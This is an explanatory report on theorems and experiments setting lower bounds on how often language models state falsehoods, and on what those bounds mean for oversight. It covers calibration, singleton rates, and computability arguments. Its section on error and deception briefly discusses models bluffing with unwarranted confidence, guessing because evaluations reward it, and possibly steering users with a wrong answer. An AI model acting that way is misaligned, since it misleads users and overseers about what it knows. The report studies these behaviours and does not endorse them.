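# Lower bounds on false statements by language models and what they mean for oversight

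## What a lower bound on false statements means

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, some of it false. It may give the wrong birthday for a little-known person or cite a court case that never took place. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for filing research that contained such cases, which they believed were real. Researchers call a plausible falsehood like this a hallucination. Several groups have proved that a language model meeting certain conditions must state some falsehoods, however well its developers build it. Such a theorem sets a lower bound on false statements. Some researchers, among them people who proved these theorems, hold that most hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer. The disagreement matters to anyone who supervises a model, because they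 can use much less extensive safeguards if the errors will soon disappear.

### How a language model produces text

In mathematical terms a language model is a probability distribution over texts. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability that depends on the tokens before it. The product of these is the probability of the whole text:

D(t₁ … tₘ) = D(t₁) × D(t₂ | t₁) × … × D(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

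A language model's probabilities can be used to predict the next word a person will write or, with random draws, to generate new text. Kalai and Vempala show how these uses differ with the example of a sentence saying that a named woman ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. "Sandwich" is an excellent prediction after "tuna" for a phone keyboard, but a program that makes up whole sentences of this form will nearly always produce false statements.

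Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model to give the highest probability it can to a very large body of text, whose sentences are not labelled true or false. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then makes the model useful and more truthful, for example through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model using people's judgements of its answers. Some of the theorems hold only for base models, but most people use models that have been through both stages.

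### Counting errors

In this report, a false statement is an untrue assertion by the model. Some authors also use "hallucination" for text that departs from a document the user supplied, such as a summary that adds a detail. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why those errors must occur, because a program that can check the output against the document can filter them out. Abstention, which means declining to answer (for instance, with "I don't know"), does not count as a false statement.

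Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 20. Its error rate, the share of all questions on which it states something false, is 20%. Its coverage, the share on which it gives a definite answer, is 80%. Its selective error, the share of its definite answers that are wrong, is 20 of 80, or 25%. Of the 40 questions it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 20 instead of declining, so its guess rate is 50%.

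The term "hallucination rate" can refer to more than one of these measures. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses it for the error rate. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses it for the guess rate, which *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines as i / (p + i + a), where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partially correct answers and a the number of abstentions. (An answer of "25" where the reference is 24.8 would be partially correct.) OpenAI's figures for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how much the measures can differ. The last three columns below are calculated from the first three.

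| | Right | Wrong (error rate) | Declined | Coverage | Selective error | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 60% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 25% | 50% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 48% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | 76% | 99% |

The two OpenAI models give about the same number of right answers, but one makes nearly three times as many false statements.

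The error rate equals the guess rate multiplied by the share of questions not answered correctly. A model that knows a great deal can therefore guess often and still rarely be wrong. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting has the best accuracy, 79%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67. So it was wrong on about 12% of the questions, which is more than half of those it didn't answer correctly. A model that knows little can also guess rarely and still often be wrong. Jackson and colleagues placed Claude 4.5 Haiku among the more reliable models of 2025 for its guess rate of 26%, but it answered 16% of the questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly.

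### Calibration and arbitrary facts

The best-known lower bound assumes that a model is calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it assigns match how often the events occur. Kalai and Vempala use an example from the statistician A. P. Dawid, in which a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Calibration is a weak requirement, because a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning meets it, even though her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

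Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with probability z appear, on average, in a fraction z of naturally occurring text. Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday. If a calibrated model produces a birthday for this person, it has no basis for favouring one date, so it spreads its probability over all 365, of which 364 are false. There is nothing wrong with these probabilities, but a single date drawn from them and stated as fact is almost certainly false.

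*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining tends to produce calibration. If a model gave all its likelier texts somewhat too much probability, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, and a training process that can make such a simple adjustment will already have made it. This fits measurements of OpenAI's GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model was well calibrated and the post-trained model was less so. The loss of calibration is not obviously bad, because evenly spread probabilities indicate that the model lacks the answer, and later training can make it respond "I don't know" in such cases. OpenAI adds that recognising ignorance can be easier for a small model. A model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

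A person's birthday follows from no rule, so a model can state it reliably only if it was in the training data. A model can, however, learn the rule for comparing numbers and apply it to pairs that were not in its training data, such as 572 and 120,523. OpenAI compares this to sorting photographs of pets. A program trained on millions of photographs labelled "cat" or "dog" learns to tell the animals apart, but if the labels were the pets' birthdays, it would keep making mistakes no matter how advanced the algorithm.

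Models make mistakes about rule-governed facts, but a better model can avoid them. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in a chain of reasoning, correctly answered 1. Models also rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, even though capitals are arbitrary, because the training text repeats them, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Arbitrary facts are hard when the text mentions them once or not at all. Many facts fall between the two types. What a person had for lunch, for example, is arbitrary unless she eats the same thing every day.

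### Three claims with one name

"Hallucination is inevitable" can mean that a model errs on at least one input, that it errs on infinitely many inputs, or that its error rate is at least a certain value. Authors and journalists have reported all three claims in similar words, but the claims have very different consequences for a user.

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat the truth as a function f that assigns each input its one correct output. They first prove that, for any collection of models that a program could list one by one, there is an f for which every model on the list errs on at least one input. They construct f by diagonalization, choosing its values so that it disagrees with each model in turn. A user might never type that input. Xu and colleagues anticipate this objection and also prove that f can be chosen so that every model on the list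 errs on infinitely many inputs.

A model can err on infinitely many inputs and still err very rarely in use. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example along these lines. Suppose the possible questions are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and users ask question 1 with probability 1/2, question 2 with probability 1/4 and question 3 with probability 1/8, halving each time. A model that errs on every question after the tenth errs on infinitely many questions, but a user meets an error on average once in 1,024 questions. If the errors start after the thirtieth question, the rate is less than one in a billion.

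Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, whatever the truth may be, some training algorithm will make the probability of a false output arbitrarily small, given enough correct training data. Their algorithm just memorises short inputs, and the data it needs grow exponentially with the length of those inputs, so it is not a practical way to build a better chatbot. But the result shows that the fact that a model gets infinitely many inputs wrong cannot, by itself, explain the errors people see.

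A lower bound on the rate of false statements limits how rare they can be. Showing only that errors are possible is trivial, because any model that gives every string some positive probability has some chance of producing a false one, and that chance could be too small to matter. Kalai and Vempala therefore set out to prove a bound on the rate. For arbitrary facts, their bound is roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once, minus an allowance for miscalibration. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, the base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

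Even this figure applies only when birthdays come up in the same proportions as in the training text, so a person who asks only about celebrities should see fewer errors, and one who asks only about private citizens may well see more. It also applies only to calibrated models. Kalai and Vempala write that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable, since post-training can lower the rate by giving up some calibration.

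Results from computability are easily misread as proof that every model must state falsehoods. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses diagonalization to show that every model has "specific queries" on which it hallucinates, and concludes that hallucination-free models are "mathematically impossible". Suzuki and colleagues found such results cited as fundamental limitations in an online encyclopedia and in the press, where one journalist wrote that hallucinations "can't be stopped". But Kalai and colleagues describe an ordinary computable program that never states a falsehood. It answers what it can using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know".

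The program does not refute the theorem of Xu and colleagues, because their definition allows exactly one correct output for each input, which makes "I don't know" a hallucination wherever f prescribes something else. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, counts only incorrect definite answers as errors. A system that always abstains is then never wrong, so the useful question is how much a system can cover without making any errors. Imamura proves that this coverage has limits in some formal domains, and adds that the theorem does not estimate how often real models err.

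### Error and deception

A false statement is a lie, in the ordinary sense, only if the speaker believes it is false, and deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something false. The theorems bound honest error. They relate the probabilities of texts to the truth of those texts, without reference to beliefs or aims, and a model with no aims can satisfy their assumptions.

Kalai and Vempala use the word "lie" in a narrower sense, in which a model can be said to lie when it states something that disagrees with its training data. This follows a distinction between factuality and truthfulness that Evans and colleagues drew in 2021. If the training data contain only truths, every false statement is a lie in this sense, so a lower bound on false statements is also a lower bound on lies. However, a lie in this sense doesn't require any intent to mislead.

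Bluffing is a harder case. Kalai and Vempala cite studies in which a model's own token probabilities or internal activity helped to identify its hallucinations, and Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in a written exam. A model that states a date without qualification, despite assigning it a low probability, conveys more confidence than that probability supports. The model is not being candid, but it need not want the listener to be wrong, just as a bluffing student hopes to have guessed right. Bluffing therefore differs from a case where the model has the correct answer available and gives another to steer its user. The lower bounds do not predict how often that happens, and counting wrong answers does not distinguish it from an honest mistake.

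### Five positions

Researchers have offered five main accounts of why models state falsehoods, several of which *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) lists side by side. Kalai and Vempala hold that a calibrated base model must get arbitrary facts wrong at about the rate at which such facts appear only once in its training data. Xu and colleagues attribute falsehoods to a limit of computability, since no computable model can match every computable truth. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) argue that a model without enough memory to store all its arbitrary facts exactly makes the best use of its space by giving some falsehoods high confidence, even if its training was perfect and it is free to abstain. According to Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, a model that goes beyond its training text must,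 for many kinds of language, either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Kalai, Nachum and their co-authors argue that hallucination persists because most tests score a wrong answer no worse than "I don't know", which leads developers to select models that guess.

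## Statistical limits from facts seen only once

Kalai and Vempala's lower bound depends on an estimate of how much the training text leaves out. Nobody can count the missing facts, but a method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 estimates how often they will come up.

Suppose a town newsletter has printed 1,000 reports of what residents had for lunch, and 200 of them describe a lunch that no other report mentions. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next report describes a new lunch is the share of these singletons, called the singleton rate, which is 20%. The estimate is reasonable because a report picked at random from the 1,000 has a 20% chance of describing a lunch that none of the other 999 mention, and the next report should describe a new lunch about as often. On average, the estimate exceeds the true probability by at most 1/n for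 a sample of n reports. In any one sample, the two usually differ by no more than a small multiple of 1/√n, however common or rare the lunches are.

A larger training set repeats some rare facts but also brings in new ones. Kalai and Vempala note that in power-law distributions, where a few items are very common and many are rare, a constant fraction of the distinct items often appears exactly once even as the dataset grows. Developers also delete duplicate passages from training data, which leaves more facts with a single mention. The minutes of public meetings, for example, are full of details recorded nowhere else.

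### Kalai and Vempala's theorem

The theorem concerns a large, finite set of plausible claims, such as every combination of a resident, a food, a restaurant and a day. The model trains on n documents drawn independently from one unchanging source, then writes documents without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala assume that each document makes at most one claim and that the training documents contain no false ones. They also assume that false claims outnumber true ones by a factor of at least e^s, for some large s. Their most important assumption is regularity, which means that, given the training text, all claims absent from it are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability of appearing in future text. The training text therefore doesn't help the model tell which of the absent claims are true.

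Calibration here applies to claims, not to individual words. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, is naturally calibrated word by word, but it rarely states a definite falsehood because it mostly produces gibberish. To measure calibration for claims, Kalai and Vempala group claims to which the model gives similar probabilities, and give each claim the average real-world probability of its group. Miscalibration is the total variation distance between these averages and the model's own probabilities, meaning the largest difference between the two in the total probability of any set of claims. It is 0 for a calibrated model and can't exceed 1.

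Now suppose a model is trained on the newsletter. About 20% of future reports will describe lunches that the model has not seen. If the model gives all unseen lunches zero probability, its miscalibration is 20%, because as a group they have 20% of the real probability and none of the model's. Giving every lunch, seen or unseen, the same probability doesn't help, because there are so many unseen lunches that they would receive nearly all the probability. A calibrated model must therefore put about 20% of its probability on unseen lunches, although its training text doesn't show which of them took place. If one in 1,000 did, the false ones receive about 19.98%.

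For any training algorithm, with probability at least 1 − γ,

rate of false claims ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/γ − √(6 ln(6/γ)/n)

Here γ is the permitted chance that the inequality fails, and a smaller γ gives a weaker bound. The term 3e^(−s)/γ covers two small losses in the proof. One arises because the model will sometimes produce a true unseen claim by luck, and the other because averaging within groups can move some probability from unseen claims to seen ones. Under the assumptions, each loss is at most e^(−s) on average. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k, so the two losses together exceed 3e^(−s)/γ with probability at most 2γ/3. The last term covers the sampling error of the Good-Turing estimate, which exceeds that term with probability at most the remaining γ/3.

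These corrections are small when false claims are plentiful. With a million false claims for every true one, 100 million documents and γ = 1%, they total less than a tenth of a percentage point. Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of all posts about lunches describe something that appears only once. If so, about half of a calibrated model's statements about lunches would be fabricated. The theorem applies separately to each type of fact, so a model can have a high lower bound on false statements about lunches and none on those about capital cities.

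Kalai and Vempala describe an algorithm that nearly meets this bound, so proving a much higher one would require assumptions beyond calibration. The algorithm spreads a total probability equal to the singleton rate evenly over unseen claims and the rest evenly over seen ones. It never states falsehoods more often than the singleton rate, and with probability at least 1 − γ its miscalibration is at most 3√(ln(4/γ)/n). It would make a poor language model, since it mentions common and rare facts equally often.

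### From generating to classifying

Kalai and colleagues later found a more general bound, released as a preprint in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. The bound relates a model's errors in generating text to the errors it would make in judging whether a text is valid.

They divide the plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. Imagine an examiner who tosses a coin to choose each item on a test. On heads the examiner draws a text from real language, which the authors assume to be free of errors, and on tails picks a member of E uniformly at random. A simple rule turns the language model into a judge: call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and invalid otherwise. The misclassification rate is the share of test items that the rule gets wrong. Nobody needs to run this test,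 since it serves only to prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ measures miscalibration at a single probability threshold, 1/|E|. Texts to which the model gives a probability above this threshold make up some share of the model's output and some share of real text, and δ is the difference between the two shares.

The proof deals separately with texts above and below this threshold. Above the threshold, the rule's only mistakes are errors that it calls valid. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, because the examiner picks an error half the time, and each error is equally likely to be picked. The model generates each of these misclassified errors with probability greater than 1/|E|, so they contribute at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

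Below the threshold, the rule's only mistakes are valid texts that it classifies as invalid. Suppose that texts below the threshold make up 30% of real language. The rule misclassifies all of that 30%, since it is all valid, and this adds 15% to the misclassification rate because real language supplies half the test. By the definition of δ, at least 30% − δ of the model's output lies below the threshold. At most |V|/|E| of this output can be valid, because there are only |V| valid texts and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The remainder, at least 30% − δ − |V|/|E|, consists of errors. This is again twice the contribution to the misclassification rate, less the two correction terms, and adding the two cases gives the bound.

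Some models make no errors, and the inequality must hold for them too. A model that always outputs "I don't know" puts all its probability on a text that makes up, say, 10% of real language, so its δ is 90%. A model that only repeats facts from its training text also makes no errors. If 20% of real text states facts missing from the training text, the rule misclassifies that 20%, which is 10% of the test. Doubling this gives 20%, and subtracting δ, which is also about 20%, lowers the bound to about zero.

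Pretraining usually leads away from such models because it minimizes cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln g(x) over real texts x, where g(x) is the model's probability for x. Let T be the set of texts above the threshold, with total probability g(T) under the model and p(T) in real language. Now multiply the model's probability for every text in T by a factor r and rescale so that all the probabilities sum to 1. The loss changes by

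−p(T) ln r + ln(r g(T) + 1 − g(T))

At r = 1, the slope of this expression is g(T) − p(T), and its absolute value is δ. If the model puts 70% of its probability on texts that make up 60% of real language, the slope is 0.1, so a slightly smaller r lowers the loss. Training therefore pushes δ towards zero.

A low loss does not guarantee a small δ. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise writes like an ordinary language model. It hallucinates less than 1% of the time, yet its loss exceeds the ordinary model's by at most log₂ 100 (about 6.6) bits per document, which is little for a long document. Training would not normally stop there, since taking probability away from "yay" would lower the loss further. The slope argument also concerns the loss on new text. A model trained on the same examples many times can keep lowering its loss on them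 while its calibration on new text gets worse.

Facts that are missing from the training text are not the only cause of misclassification. The model may also be of a kind that can't represent the right pattern. For questions with exactly one correct answer and no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a bound without a calibration term:

error rate ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × lowest achievable misclassification rate

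Here C is the number of choices, and the lowest achievable rate is the smallest misclassification rate that any model of the given kind could reach as a judge. The paper's example is a trigram model that has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind", and the same sentence beginning with "He". A trigram model uses only the two words before the gap, which are "out of" in both sentences, so it can't distinguish them. Its best misclassification rate is 1/2, and with C = 2 its error rate is at least 1/2, however much text it is trained on.

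### Prompts and abstention

Kalai and Vempala's theorem doesn't cover prompts or abstention, although people usually ask a language model questions and it can decline to answer. The theorem is also of little use for birthdays, which have only 364 false dates for each true one. Its lower bound subtracts the term 3e^(−s)/γ from the singleton rate. For birthdays at 99% confidence, that term is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, which is more than most singleton rates.

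Kalai and colleagues handle this case with their Theorem 3. Each prompt, such as a question about a certain person's birthday, has one correct answer, which nature picks uniformly at random from a set of possible answers, independently of all the others. The training data consist of N prompts with responses. Some responses give the correct answer and others are "I don't know", in proportions that may vary from prompt to prompt. A prompt is a singleton if it appears with an answer exactly once, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N. For any training algorithm, with probability at least 99%,

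error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has.

The proof has to show that the model is bad at classifying statements about facts it hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues observe that if a person's birthday is missing from the training data, training would produce the same model whatever the birthday was. The date can therefore be treated as if it were drawn at random after training. Suppose the model, used as a classifier, labels 73 of the 365 possible dates valid. The true date has an 80% chance of being among the 292 labeled invalid, and on average 20% of the wrong dates are labeled valid. True and false dates each make up half the test, so the expected misclassification rate is 50%, and it would be the same for any number of dates labeled valid. Doubling the 50% means that the model errs on nearly all the cases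 where real text would answer a question that the training data never answered, and the singleton rate estimates how common these cases are. The term 2/m appears because each prompt has two valid responses, the true answer and "I don't know".

For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and N = 100 million, 2/m is 2/364, or 0.5 percentage points, and the sampling term is (35 + 6 × 18.4)/10,000, or 1.5 points, so the error rate is at least 18.0% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also give an efficient, perfectly calibrated algorithm with an upper bound on its error rate that holds with probability at least 99%. The bound is the singleton rate × M/(M + 1) + 13/√N, where M is the largest number of wrong answers, and it equals 20.1% here. The sampling terms are larger for smaller datasets, as the table shows for the same singleton rate.

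| Training examples (N) | Lower bound, before subtracting δ | Upper bound for the calibrated algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The calibrated algorithm also shows why clean training data with many abstentions would not solve the problem. It memorizes every answer it has seen. For a prompt whose answer it has not seen, it outputs "I don't know" exactly as often as that response occurs in real text, and otherwise picks an answer at random. If people answer a certain kind of question 90% of the time, the algorithm also gives a definite answer 90% of the time when it has not seen the answer, but the people knew the answer and the algorithm is picking at random. To avoid these errors, a model has to abstain more often than the people whose text it imitates, which makes it miscalibrated.

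### How well the assumptions hold

Real training data contain errors, and models often repeat them, so assuming clean data probably makes the bounds too low. The other assumptions could make them too high. Most documents contain many facts, for example, and Kalai and Vempala concede that this might make models less likely to hallucinate, in which case their bound would not apply. Facts can also overlap, since someone who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday has also eaten at that restaurant. The classification bound avoids some of these difficulties by counting any text with at least one falsehood as an error. For long texts, it therefore sets a minimum for the share of texts that contain an error, rather than the share of claims that are wrong.

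The assumption that nothing helps a model infer unseen facts is more doubtful, since many people's lunches follow habits. Kalai and Vempala allow for some of this with a number r, which limits how many times more probable the most likely unseen claim can be than the average one. The term 3e^(−s)/γ then becomes 3re^(−s)/γ. With a million false claims for every true one and r = 1,000, this term lowers the bound by 30 percentage points at 99% confidence. If people's lunches are very predictable, r is so large that the bound is useless.

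Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, replace this assumption because it leaves almost no room for a model to say something both new and true. They add a "frontier" of unseen claims, such as plausible formulas for new materials, each of which has a probability between α and β of being true given the training data. They prove that the expected ratio of true to false statements from the frontier lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every frontier claim has an even chance of being true, the model makes, on average, one discovery for each falsehood. A calibrated model with a singleton rate of 20%, whose unseen claims all came from such a frontier, would then state falsehoods about 10% of the time instead of 20%. Partial knowledge can therefore substantially lower the minimum rate of falsehoods, but it removes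 that minimum only if the model can determine with near certainty whether unseen claims are true.

Calibration is the assumption developers can most easily change. Both bounds subtract a miscalibration term, δ, so they no longer guarantee any errors if δ is as large as the singleton rate. Post-training can have this effect, but how far it does so in deployed models is an empirical question. A model can also be miscalibrated because it has learned to guess on tests that reward guessing. Such a model may give a date where real text would say "I don't know", and its error rate can be well above the singleton rate.

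The error rate also depends on the prompts. If each prompt contains the facts the answer needs, the model does not need to make anything up. Kalai and Vempala also give the opposite example of a prompt beginning "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true completion, so a model that mostly completes it with names will have a very high error rate. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, start from the same model of facts but relate false statements to how often a language model says something new.

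### Invented references

Language models are known for citing books and articles that don't exist, but the singleton rate does not explain these errors. Authors want people to find their work, so most titles appear many times in the training text. Kalai and Vempala point out that even a paper nobody cites is usually listed on its authors' CVs, on their institutions' web pages and in several indexes. Apart from very recent publications, few references are singletons, so the lower bound on false references is close to zero.

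This is consistent with the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate, but it means that invented references need another explanation. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity, since a model may have far more parameters than there are articles but must also use them to store everything else it has learned. Kalai and colleagues similarly point to poor representation, noting that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles compiled from the same training text. Such a database would help with references even if it contained only what the model had already read, but it would not help with a birthday missing from the training text unless someone added the date.

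### Experimental tests

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theorem in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by building training sets with different singleton rates. They copied each fact a random number of times and then sampled from the copies. They drew the number of copies from a Pareto distribution, which gives a few facts many copies and most facts few, and varied the singleton rate by changing the distribution's shape.

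Miao and Kearns first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and a generated record counted as a hallucination if it was false. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate can stay below the singleton rate because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Miao and Kearns did not try to confirm the inequality term by term because they found that the exact relationship varied with the type and size of model. A bigram model can also join the start of one film's record to the end of another's, so some of its errors probably reflect its simplicity and not a lack of data. The experiment is therefore better evidence that hallucinations increase with the singleton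 rate than it is for the exact numbers in the theorem.

Miao and Kearns then made models less calibrated without changing the singleton rate. In one experiment, they counted the word pairs from 312 of 5,000 film records (about 6%) one extra time. In some cases this halved the hallucination rate. They attribute this to the model becoming overconfident about the repeated records and so drawing less often from the uncertain ones, where true and false claims look alike. The effect disappeared when they repeated every record, because that restored the original relative frequencies.

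They also fine-tuned four small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, on synthetic biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models again hallucinated less when the singleton rate was lower. With a singleton rate of 27.65%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training cut the hallucination rate of one model, T5-small, by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly level, but would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

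The results differed for two versions of GPT-2, which, like most current chatbots, is a decoder-only model that generates text from left to right. Repetition late in training increased hallucination in these models, while repetition early in training reduced it by 8–10%. Repetition at both stages had little or no effect on any of the four models. The 40% figure is therefore a poor guide to how the method would affect a modern chatbot. Miao and Kearns also warn that the method could make a model bring up the repeated facts too often. They did not test whether it harms the learning of rules, such as those of arithmetic.

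Outside such experiments, the miscalibration term is hard to measure because nobody knows the true distribution of facts. Miao and Kearns prove a version of the bound that replaces this term with √(D/2). Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's total probability for each group of claims is from that group's frequency in the training sample. The replacement adds a sampling term of about 2.7 percentage points for 200 groups and 100,000 examples.

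Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned larger models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, on data with singleton rates from 0% to 100% and measured how often the models found correct answers that were not in the data. In the main task, a model received a set of chemical elements, some desired properties and a description of a crystal structure without the names of its atoms, and had to propose the exact formula. A training example was a singleton if no other example had the same combination of elements. The test materials had entered a public database after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

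More singletons led to more discoveries. In 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b found the right formula for 27.8% of the test materials when every training example was a singleton, compared with 21.3% when none was. The trend also appeared in a second task, proposing edits to DNA sequences. A further test checked whether singletons helped merely by making the training data more varied. Every training set in that test contained the same 5,000 combinations of elements, and discoveries still rose with the singleton rate.

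Falsehoods also rose for held-out materials from the same version of the database as the training data. A higher singleton rate made gpt-oss-20b propose more unseen formulas for these materials, both right and wrong. This fits the theorem, since more singletons mean more probability on unseen claims. For materials added to the database later, 98–99% of the model's output was unseen formulas at every singleton rate, and a higher rate shifted some of it from wrong formulas to right ones. These later materials had a markedly different mix of elements, and the theorem does not cover them because the Good-Turing estimate applies only to the distribution that produced the training sample. The count of falsehoods also somewhat overstates errors, because a formula that meets all the requirements still counts as wrong if it differs from the one in the database.

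Uzunoglu and colleagues also tested the role of calibration by training gpt-oss-20b on the same second-stage data three or five times instead of once. This repetition did not change the singleton rate of the original data, but calibration error on the test materials was now higher at higher singleton rates, and those higher rates no longer brought more discoveries. Both teams built their training sets for the purpose, so these results do not show the singleton rate of companies' pretraining text or how large the floor is for their models.

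## Computational limits on always answering correctly

A model can have every fact it needs and still answer wrongly when working out the answer takes more computation than it can do. The statistical lower bound concerns facts missing from the training text, so it does not cover these errors. Computability theory studies which questions a program can answer with unlimited time and memory, and complexity theory studies how much time and memory the answers take. Researchers have used both to argue that language models must state falsehoods.

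### A truth that contradicts every model

Xu and colleagues represent the truth as a function f that gives one correct answer to each input, and a language model as a program that always produces an answer after finitely many steps. They ask whether any training procedure could guarantee a model that agrees with f on every input, whatever f is.

Suppose there are only three models and all answers are numbers. The upper part of this table shows each model's answers to three questions, and the last two rows show two ways to build f.

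| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model B | 4 | **2** | 1 |
| Model C | 5 | 2 | **9** |
| f, one error for each model | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| f, errors without end | 5 | 8 | 10 |

The first version of f adds one to each bold number on the diagonal. Model A is therefore wrong on question 1, model B on question 2 and model C on question 3. Model C happens to be right on question 1, but one error from each model is enough for the argument.

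The same construction works for an infinite list of models, as long as a program can print the list. One such list contains every model that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Xu and colleagues note that this covers all existing language models. They also list each model once for every number of training examples it might have seen, so a model with more training is also on the list. The construction avoids circularity if the examples come in order, because a model trained on the first j of them stands at position j or later, and by then f already has values for those examples.

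In the second version of f, the correct answer to question n is one more than the largest answer that any of the first n models gives to it. On question 2, models A and B answer 7 and 2, so the correct answer is 8. Model A is wrong on every question, model B on every question from the second onwards, and model C on every question from the third onwards. Every model on the list is therefore wrong on all but finitely many questions.

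A program can compute f by running the models and changing their answers, so some program is right about everything in this imagined world, but it isn't on the list of models. Xu and colleagues also prove that, for any list of possible truths that a program can print, some model learns whichever one is correct from finitely many examples and makes no errors after that. The model can simply use the first function on the list that fits all the examples so far, since each wrong one before the truth will eventually conflict with an example. The negative theorem therefore matters in practice only if the truth about real questions lies outside the class that a model can learn. The theorem gives no reason to think so, because its f depends only on the models' answers.

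### The halting problem

Programmers sometimes ask whether a piece of code will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no program gives the right answer in every case. Suppose a program H did. Then someone could write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H is therefore wrong about what D does when given its own text.

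*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* includes a short proof that a model forced to answer "stops" or "runs forever" for every program errs on infinitely many of them. If it erred on only, say, 50, a programmer could add a table with the 50 correct answers and so solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

In *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) apply undecidability to language models. They divide the production of an answer into stages, such as retrieving information, interpreting the user's intent and generating text, and argue that each stage has some chance of error that nobody can remove. For the generation stage, they claim that whether a language model will stop generating is undecidable. From this they argue that a model can't determine in advance what it will output, and that no training can rule out false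 or contradictory output.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because undecidability means only that no single method works for all programs. People can still prove things about a particular program. For example, a program that answers from a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never states a falsehood, as reading its code shows. Developers also cap the length of a model's output, so the model always stops, and they can inspect a finished answer before a user sees it.

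The argument about retrieval also has a technical flaw. Banerjee and colleagues model the search for a fact as deciding whether a machine accepts only the correct string. They then assume that a method for deciding this would also decide whether a machine accepts a given string, a problem known to be undecidable. But a machine that accepts the correct string and one other would fail the "only" test, even though it accepts the correct string. Rice's theorem repairs the step, because it shows that every non-trivial question about what programs compute is undecidable. The repaired result still concerns machines in general, not any particular language model.

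Banerjee and colleagues also argue that no training data can be complete. They consider a model that outputs "there exist true facts beyond the facts in my training database". If the sentence is false, the model has stated a falsehood. If it is true, the training data can't verify it, which Banerjee and colleagues also count as a hallucination. But the sentence is true of every real model, so a real model that outputs it makes no false statement.

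### Infinitely many errors that users rarely meet

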